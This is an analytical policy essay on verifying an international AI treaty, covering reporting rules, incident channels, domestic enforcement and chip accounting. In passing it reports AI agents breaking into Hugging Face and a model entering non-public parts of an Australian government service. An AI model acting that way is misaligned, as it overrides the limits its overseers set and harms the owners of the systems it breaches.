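The MIRI draft's schedule is not unusually demanding for an arms control agreement. New START, the American-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that was in force from 2011 to 2026, required each side to report individual changes much faster.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Nuclear material and facility designs; under the Additional Protocol, also related sites and exports | Weapons, production facilities, and industrial plants handling listed chemicals | Numbers, types and locations of missiles, launchers and bombers, with identifiers | Chips in covered clusters, chip transfers, training runs |
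| First report | 30 days after the month of entry into force; 180 days under the Additional Protocol | 30 days | 45 days | 120 days |
| Updates | 30 days after any month with a change; yearly and quarterly reports under the Additional Protocol | Yearly | Every six months, with most changes reported within five days | Every 90 days |
| Advance notice | Normally two weeks before preparing larger exports of material | 30 days before transfers of the most dangerous chemicals | 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory | 14 days for chip transfers; before the start of a monitored training run |
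| Recipient | IAEA | The convention's organisation, which shares declarations with members | The other party | The technical body, which shares training reports with the United States and China |

The Additional Protocol requires states to report exports of certain nuclear equipment every quarter, and NNSA notes that a state with no exports has to file a "null declaration". The other parties can then tell whether a state had no exports or forgot to report. This rule would be worth copying in an AI treaty, which could require the same statement from a state that had no large training runs.

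The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires forecasts. Sixty days before each year begins, members declare the activities they expect at certain plants that year, and within 90 days of its end they report what took place. An annual forecast of large training runs would help inspectors plan their visits, although AI developers may not know their plans that far ahead.

INFCIRC/153 requires the report on each part of a facility to include the difference between the amount of nuclear material recorded in the books and the amount found in a physical count. A small discrepancy is normal in a plant that handles powders and liquids. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so their owners should be able to account for every one.

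States also have to report in the same form for their figures to be comparable. The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) gives governments a common format for reports under the Additional Protocol. The MIRI draft leaves many such details to annexes that the parties would write later.

New START shows how quickly the flow of information can stop. The United States and Russia exchanged about 25,000 notifications in the treaty's first twelve years. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and ended the routine exchanges, and the treaty expired three years later. Missiles last for decades, so the old figures remained useful for a while. A chip register would go out of date much sooner because companies install new hardware constantly.

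### Narrative reports

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to report within two years of joining (Article 24). The report goes to the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all the treaty's members, and must describe what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address risks from private companies. Parties then report periodically, in a format the conference chooses.

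The convention enters into force three to four months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. It was short of that number in mid-2025. The Council's treaty office publishes the list of ratifications, where readers can check whether the convention has since entered into force.

A report under Article 24 might describe a new law, a supervisory office and a training course for judges. Other governments can read the law and ask whether the office has enough staff, which may embarrass a government into doing more. But they can't check the report against independent measurements, because it describes nothing they could measure. The Harrow Point declaration, by contrast, lists 2,048 serial numbers, any of which could be found in another country. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available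 for use, so it doesn't cover most of what an AI treaty would limit.

Narrative reports can still help with duties that leave no physical trace, such as the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. A state could report how it reviews research projects and how many it has stopped. The other parties would learn how the system is supposed to work, but they would need interviews or whistleblowers to find out whether it works that way.

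### The US-China incident channel

Registers and forecasts describe normal operations, but a treaty also needs a way to report accidents. The United States and China have agreed to create one without any treaty limits on AI. Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that the proposal before the September summit was for each country to alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

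The two governments then announced almost the same result. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, in which the governments promise a dialogue on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The announcements did not commit either government to sending warnings through the channel. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz found it unclear what the notifications would contain.

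The November talks were supposed to take this further. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shortly before the presidents met in Shenzhen, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the alert mechanism was not yet working and that the governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

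The meeting on 19 November does not seem to have answered these questions. The Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent afterwards described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, but Reuters' report of his remarks, carried by AsiaOne, does not mention the channel. The channel's thresholds, staffing and follow-up remain unsettled on the public record up to late November. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

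Progress has been slow partly for political reasons. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, as insisting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, observes that China has not publicly set out a clear agenda. It also sees the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a reason for the two countries to keep talking.

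### Incidents with an unknown cause

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test for any reporting rule, because for several days nobody had publicly identified the cause. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and press coverage, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

If the target had been a Chinese platform, officials in Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the American government was responsible for the attack. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria for alerts, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack by the other. The two governments would have needed to talk before either had an explanation.

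A duty to report "AI incidents" would not have helped, because nobody could yet be sure that this was one. A 72-hour deadline, as in the FRONTIER Act bill, starting from Hugging Face's disclosure would have expired on 19 July, a day before OpenAI identified its agents. If the 72 hours had started only once the cause was known, the government would not have had to report until after the most dangerous days had passed.

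Nuclear agreements avoid this problem by tying the duty to what a state has noticed. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. INFCIRC/153 requires a special report "without delay" if unusual circumstances lead a state to believe that there "is or may have been" a loss of nuclear material above a set amount. The IAEA can then ask for clarification and carry out a special inspection. The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires the reporting state to give the cause only as far as it knows or assumes it, and to provide more information as it becomes available.

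An AI treaty could follow the same pattern. A state would send a first alert within perhaps 24 hours of a serious effect, such as the loss of control over many computers. The alert would give the time, the systems affected and whether the incident was continuing, but could leave the cause blank. The state would then send updates at fixed intervals until it could explain the incident.

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a low threshold would bury serious alerts among routine ones. Governments might also delay sending an alert because it may expose a weakness in their systems or look like an admission that they have broken the treaty. Drafters could specify that sending an alert is not an admission of a violation, and that alerts can omit technical details that would help an attacker. By contrast, the MIRI draft requires a party to report and stop a forbidden training run only after discovering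 it.

A channel between two countries also leaves out all the others. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. Australia would not have been warned through the US-China channel. The 1986 convention requires a state to notify the IAEA and every country that a nuclear accident may affect, and an AI treaty could require the same for incidents that spread through computer networks.

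## How a state would oversee its own developers

Almost everything a state would declare under an AI treaty comes from company records, such as purchase orders, rental contracts, chip logs and training code. To obtain these records, each state party needs a law that binds the companies and a national authority to apply it.

### From treaty to domestic law

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is an obvious model for this step. It requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Those penalties must also cover the member's citizens abroad. Each member must also designate a national authority as the contact point for the convention's organisation and other governments, and tell the organisation which laws it has passed.

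Under a shorter duty in the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, each party promises that it "prohibits and prevents" development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". A government can prohibit something by passing a law, but a promise to prevent it is closer to a duty to ensure it does not happen. Scher and colleagues expect governments to use both new and existing powers, and point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

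Passing the law can take years. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. The convention took effect that month, and the first US declaration was due within 30 days. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, the Commerce Department issued its rules for the chemical industry at the end of 1999, and international inspectors began visiting American industrial plants in May 2000. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for the first register of chips. A government that began drafting its law only after the treaty took effect would almost certainly miss that deadline, so negotiators might require states to have a working law and authority before they join.

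Legislators can also weaken what diplomats have agreed. When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required that no sample collected in the United States leave the country for laboratory analysis. A similar rule under an AI treaty might keep all chip logs inside the country, and the other parties would probably adopt the same restriction.

Another problem is that a treaty's definitions can be too broad to copy into criminal law. The American chemical weapons law repeats the convention's broad definitions, and prosecutors used it against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door of her husband's lover. In 2014 the Supreme Court overturned her conviction because Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover such a local crime. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may also be too broad and should not cover obviously safe programs such as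 spellcheckers. Even if diplomats leave the exact definition to a later annex, a company facing prosecution needs to know exactly what the law forbids.

### Powers of the national authority

Nuclear safeguards show how a national authority can do much of the routine work. Each state must run its own system to account for nuclear material. Operators measure what they hold and report it to the authority, which sends reports to the IAEA for its inspectors to check. The safeguards agreement requires the IAEA to take account of how well the national system works, so a state with reliable accounts can expect fewer inspections.

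An authority for AI chips would have sources that foreign inspectors lack, including customs entries, tax returns, company registers and applications for grid connections. If an importer's customs entries showed 5,000 AI chips and its customers had registered only 4,200, the authority could ask where the other 800 were before any foreign government noticed the gap.

The law could require companies to register or to apply for a licence. Registration gives the authority information but no veto, and it would be enough for the MIRI draft's list of chip clusters. The draft requires approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, so the law would have to require a licence before a company starts one. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests introducing licensing in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier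 runs, later submit a risk assessment like the safety case for a nuclear power station, and eventually wait for permission. Belfield had runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP in mind, which a few companies could attempt once or twice a year. The MIRI draft's approval band starts 10,000 times lower and would also cover universities and small firms, so the authority would need a quick procedure for routine cases.

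The authority also needs the power to demand records, question staff and enter buildings. Under the American rules for chemical inspections, officials first ask the owner for consent. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine visit to a declared plant, or a criminal search warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. This protects companies from arbitrary searches, but a warrant hearing could delay a challenge inspection, which depends on short notice to be effective. An AI law could reduce the delay by making consent to inspection a condition of every licence to run a large cluster.

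Penalties have to be large compared with the cost of the offence. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 280,000 chip-hours. At 2025 rental prices of about $2 to $3 an hour, that is less than $1 million, not counting staff, data and failed attempts. California's main frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation, which a determined developer could budget for. EU fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Belfield suggests that governments could also refuse to let an offending company accumulate advanced chips, which would matter even to one with plenty of cash.

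### What existing AI laws could supply

Several governments already collect information about advanced models. The table compares the main laws, with the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 in the last row.

| Instrument | Who reports | Trigger | Who checks | Can the data go to foreign bodies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission's AI Office | Yes, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU |
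| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and the attorney general enforces | In practice, through the federal government |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | An office in the Department of Financial Services | In practice, through the federal government |
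| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Companies that offer services to the public | A service able to influence public opinion | The Cyberspace Administration of China | At the government's discretion |
| White House accord | Internal teams and auditors report to the company's board | None | An auditor that the company hires | No provision |

The EU has the most to offer a treaty authority. *Article 52*, the European Commission's published text of the notification procedure, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. Developers plan large runs well ahead, so a notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission can also designate a model that no company has reported, and it publishes a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk.

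The European Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can demand documents from model developers under Article 91 and, if those are not enough, evaluate a model itself under Article 92. A spokesman told reporters in September that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

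The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler adds that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A treaty authority could use such a channel to learn of hidden training runs.

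American state laws would supply different information. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, so it covers systems the public may never see. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In October California added a process for validating AI auditors, which could help a treaty authority find qualified auditors. But American states cannot make treaties, so Congress would have to pass a federal law, or at least arrange for the states to share what they collect.

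China's rules give officials strong access to a narrower group of companies. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. Officials can require the company to explain where its training data came from, how much there was and how people labelled it. The rules do not apply to research and development that a company does not offer to the public, and they contain no computation threshold.

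All the computation thresholds in the table are above the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, so none of them would identify the smaller, permitted runs that inspectors are supposed to monitor. Legislators could fix that by changing a number, but extending what the laws cover would be harder. None of the laws requires data centre owners to report how many chips they hold, and the EU act exempts military systems and most research before a model reaches the market. A treaty authority could therefore take over useful legal powers from these laws, but would get hardly any of the data it needs for a chip register.

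### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* (thezvi) reproduces the full text, with the president's preferred term changed back to "artificial intelligence". The accord's central sentence is "we believe each company should implement the following four layers of controls and audits". Each company would monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, empower an internal team to check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

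Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding". In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in American companies compares it with the committee's stricter agreements with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. In the accord, the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times in *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) that the accord is "no substitute for hard law".

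On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines. According to CNA, each company agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by the same day each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Observers can check whether a company has hired an auditor, which partly answers the objection that the accord is unfalsifiable. However, the deadlines don't specify what the auditor must check. The controls are to cover "critical areas", which nobody had yet fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor.

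The companies may well keep these promises. Thezvi expects them to, because the steps are so basic. But he notes that OpenAI already had a board committee of this kind, which either did not hear about the problems before the Hugging Face break-in or failed to act on them. For a treaty, the larger weakness is that the information stays inside the company. No auditor has to report to the government, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common testing method, so results from different companies might not be comparable. The group of signatories is also wrong for monitoring chips. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the event but did not sign. Their companies run two of the world's largest cloud businesses.

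The promise to meet regularly also raises an antitrust problem, because competitors who agree on how fast to develop their products may break the law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI. A law implementing a treaty would have to protect companies that limit their development to comply with it.

### Staff, money and secure rooms

Few governments have an agency that could do this work today. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest bodies of its kind, had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff for all its tasks. Neither body routinely inspects data centres, and the UK institute tests models by agreement with developers, with no legal right to demand access.

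If a country had 500 covered clusters and teams of four visited each one twice a year for three days at a time, the visits would take 12,000 working days a year. That is roughly 60 extra full-time inspectors at 200 days each, not counting the staff needed to review training runs or investigate discrepancies. A large economy could manage that number, but it would be harder to find people who understand large training runs, because AI companies compete for the same engineers and can pay them far more. One answer is to charge the industry, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does to recover most of its budget from the companies it supervises.

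The authority would also need a secure place to work. The European Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on developers' own claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Belfield (2024) reported that no AI company met even the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, which is meant to stop criminal hackers and disloyal insiders. An agency that collected training code from every developer in the country would be a more attractive target than any single developer. It would be safer for officials to read the most sensitive files at the developer's site and take away only their conclusions.

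A well-equipped authority can misuse its powers, for example by searching the offices of a company that has criticised the government. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, and suggest narrow legal mandates, transparency and multilateral controls as safeguards. The authority also needs a clear right to inspect the government's own laboratories, including military ones, because otherwise it would oversee only private companies and miss the projects that worry other states most.

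### Lighter duties for states with few chips

Most countries have no frontier developers, and it would be wasteful to make all of them build such an agency. Nuclear safeguards deal with the same situation through the small quantities protocol, which dates from the 1970s and suspends most reporting and inspection duties for states that have very little nuclear material and no nuclear facilities. The original version suspended even the initial report, so the IAEA had little besides a state's own word that the state qualified.

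In 2005 the agency's board closed most of this gap. Under the revised protocol a state submits an initial report, gives notice as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and can receive inspectors. But the change applied to states with the old version only if they agreed to it. Saudi Arabia kept its old protocol while it built a research reactor, and gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024.

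An AI version could ask a state without large clusters for one short declaration a year. The safe number of chips is very small, however. At the same speed as before, the number that would reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold between two annual declarations is:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ operations per second × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 32 chips

Four ordinary servers hold that many chips. A state could also lose its small status much faster than under nuclear safeguards, because a reactor takes years to build, while an existing data centre can install new servers within weeks. The exemption should therefore end when someone orders the chips, and the exporting state should also report the order in case the importer doesn't.

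Companies might also seek out lightly supervised countries, much as shipowners register vessels under foreign flags to avoid strict rules. A government that earns money from a new data centre has little reason to scrutinise the centre's customers. Belfield proposes that an international agency certify national systems of regulation, and that states without a certificate be barred from importing advanced chips. A small state could then keep its light duties while it had no large cluster, but would need a certified authority before buying one.

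### Training across borders

A single training run can involve several countries. Suppose a British developer trains a model in a Norwegian data centre, on chips that belong to a Japanese cloud company. Norway can send officials into the building, meter the electricity and order the run to stop, but its inspectors may not understand what the chips are doing if the data are encrypted. Britain can demand the code and question the engineers, but needs Norway's permission to send officials into the data centre. Japan can require the cloud company to hand over its rental contracts, unless a Norwegian subsidiary holds them and argues that Japanese law does not apply to it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the general problem that a regulator has authority over domestic companies but limited reach beyond its borders.

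The MIRI draft's phrase "borders and jurisdictions" could oblige all three governments to prevent a forbidden run, and each might assume that another was dealing with it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's duty to punish conduct abroad covers citizens but not companies, so under the same rule Britain would have to make the engineers liable but not their employer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a duty to report violations as a way to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government was behind a company's violation. A cloud provider or host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own chips or territory before an international inspector does. If inspectors later find a violation that neither reported, their silence is evidence against them, though not conclusive, because a customer can disguise a training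 run as ordinary work or divide it among several providers.

Governments have tried two ways to reach developers abroad. President Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report large training runs by foreign customers, but the department had only proposed a rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU uses access to its market. Its requests for information in August also went to Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Market access gives the EU influence over developers who want European customers, but not over those who keep their models for internal use.

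Space law offers a better rule for the Norwegian case. A satellite may have several "launching states", including the state that paid for the launch and the state it was launched from. All of them can be liable for damage, but they must agree which one registers the satellite. An AI treaty could require the host state to declare each run, since its officials can reach the chips. The developer's state would refuse to license any run, anywhere, that the host had not declared, and the chip owner's state would collect the rental contract. If all three filed their records under the same reference number, a missing entry would show which government had failed to report.

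Taiwan fits none of these roles easily, although it produces most of the world's AI chips. Many governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would object to its joining a treaty as one. Scher and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar agreement could cover Taiwan's chip factories if China accepted it.

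## Keeping count of AI chips

A register shows which chips a state claims to have on a given day. To find out whether any have gone missing since, inspectors need accounts that explain every change from one register to the next. The IAEA checks states' uranium and plutonium in this way, and calls the method nuclear material accountancy. For chips, the basic sum would be:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − certified destruction = expected stock

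For a whole country, receipts include newly made chips as well as imports. Inspectors compare the expected stock with the chips they find.

Harrow Point, the invented data centre in the sample declaration, had 2,048 chips on 30 July. Suppose it then receives 128 more, sends 32 to another site and destroys its 12 broken ones in front of inspectors. Its next register, due on 28 October, should show 2,132 chips. If inspectors find only 2,124, the operator has to explain what happened to the other eight, which is the number in one server.

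### How chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are easier to track than plutonium because they can be counted one by one, so any discrepancy means that someone has made a mistake or moved a chip. A plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel has to estimate the amount from samples. If it processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and its measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms could go missing within the margin of error, ten times the amount that the IAEA assumes may be enough for a bomb.

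AI chips go out of date within a few years, and their owners discard them. A chip thrown away without a certificate looks the same in the accounts as a stolen one. Missing chips also become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips can train a model that would originally have needed 9,000.

The accounts should list chips by model, because H100-equivalents are a rough unit. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates them by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit operations by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips thus count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Rated speed misses some of what makes newer chips useful. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while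 its capacity for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A treaty that limited inference as well as training would need a second unit to measure inference capacity.

Unlike plutonium, chips can also be used from another country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips abroad supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Most of the rented chips that could be traced were in Johor, Malaysia. Even a perfect count there would not reveal this use, because no chips would be missing. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of computing power. A data centre that does not answer questions about its customers counts as a potential violator.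 A treaty register could list large tenants as well as owners, to show who is using the chips.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

Article V of the MIRI draft requires parties to bring existing covered clusters into declared facilities. Under Article VI, the technical body tracks new chips from production to installation.

An AI chip's parts usually come from different plants. One factory prints the processor's circuits on silicon wafers, with machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the most advanced designs. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory, and an assembler builds the finished chips into servers.

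Few companies can make AI chips or the memory and machines they require. According to the notes in a companion treaty to the MIRI draft, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips use a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants support. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

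Nvidia's lead in designing AI chips is less secure than TSMC's lead in making them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. TSMC makes those chips too, so inspectors at its factories would see production shift from one designer to another, which they would miss if they monitored only Nvidia.

The table follows a chip through its life and suggests a record and a check for each step.

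| Step | Record | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Processor fabrication | Wafers started, finished and scrapped | Inspectors at the factory |
| Memory production | Stacks made, and who bought them | Packaging plants' receipts |
| Packaging and testing | Parts received, chips passed and failed | Inspectors watch the plant destroy rejects |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers of the chips in each server | Inspectors open a sample of servers |
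| Sale | Buyer, destination and date | Customs entries and the buyer's own report |
| Installation | Data centre and position in the building | Inspectors read serial numbers on site |
| Resale | Reports from both owners | Inspection at departure and arrival |
| Destruction | Certificate listing serial numbers | Inspectors watch, or examine the remains |

Inspectors can check records from one production step against records from another. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains how to work out the memory, packaging and processor capacity that each chip design uses. For example, a packaging plant that receives 800,000 memory stacks for a chip that needs eight can make at most 100,000 chips. If it reports 90,000, inspectors should find the other 80,000 stacks in storage or in the scrap records. They should examine the scrap closely, because a plant could record a working chip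 as a reject and sell it.

After a chip leaves the factory, keeping count of it depends on its chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held it and when. Printed serial numbers are a weak basis for this record because a smuggler can copy a label or move it to another server. An identifier built into the chip would be harder to fake.

Sellers already keep some of these records for export controls. The American rule of 16 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. It also ends a procedure that let chip factories and packaging plants self-certify that they could supply Chinese designers without a licence. According to ChinaTalk, TSMC and Samsung have since paused some shipments while they find out who their final customers are.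 A treaty that relied on the factories' own certificates would have the same weakness.

It is not always clear which state should collect a record, because a supplier may have its headquarters in one state and produce in another. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare the two locations. Vietnamese firms hold only one position in their map of the supply chain, but four are present on Vietnam's territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a production site alone establishes government control. The state where the plant is located can admit inspectors, and the state where its owner is headquartered can demand the sales ledger, so a treaty would need duties for both.

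Some of the states concerned already work together outside any treaty. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, signed a declaration pledging joint action against the smuggling of AI technology, VOA reports. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign, and the Chinese foreign ministry objected to exclusive groupings of this kind.

The companion treaty would use the supply chain to attract members as well as monitor them. Only parties could buy chips and the machines for making them. Chip sales between parties would have a presumption of approval. Sales of manufacturing equipment would not, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. A stock of chips loses most of its value within a few years, but a factory can produce new ones for much longer.

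China is already building its own AI chip industry, and would have to open it to inspectors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also found that Huawei became the leading source of AI computing power inside China, measured by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China is expected to produce in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

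These figures make memory a good place to monitor, but they are less reassuring than they look, because even one per cent of Nvidia's output is a very large number of chips. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025, a figure Epoch AI uses to check its own estimates, and one per cent of that is 70,000 chips.

### How many missing chips would matter

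Suppose a state declares 500,000 H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 99% of them. A shop or a warehouse might be content with that result. But the missing 1% is 5,000 chips. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit precision, the time they would need to reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold is:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) = 2 × 10⁵ seconds ≈ 2.3 days

A percentage is a poor measure of accuracy because the danger depends on the number of missing chips. About 32 chips can reach the threshold in a year. Accounts for a stock of 500,000 would have to be correct to about one chip in 16,000 to rule out a gap of that size. Those 32 chips would be a smaller fraction of a larger stock, so countries with the most chips would need the most accurate accounts.

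Inspectors could not reach this accuracy by checking a small sample. If 5,000 of the 500,000 chips were missing, checking 300 serial numbers at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 32 were missing, they would have to check about 45,000 for the same chance. Software that reads every chip's identity over a data centre's network would make a full count much cheaper, if inspectors could trust the software.

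When chips are missing, the national authority should first investigate cases where they share a buyer or a route. If 40 chips disappear from a single delivery, someone may have installed them in a hidden server room. Clerical error is the most likely explanation when 40 data centres each lose one chip, and those chips would be hard to use together.

### Chips already unaccounted for

Present records fall far short of this standard. The best evidence comes from chip smuggling into China, since the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips there since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is roughly 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

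Epoch AI combines two calculations. For the diversion estimate, it adds up the chips alleged in indictments and news investigations to have left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling assumes that investigators detect about 25% of the smuggled volume, a guess partly informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The plausible range for this detection rate is given as 10% to 80% in the main text, but 10% to 60% in a note.

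The resale estimate starts from the black market in China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by each seller's annual sales, which range from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

The table compares the results with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from an analyst at ChinaTalk.

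| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion | 2024–25 | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale | 2024–25 | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

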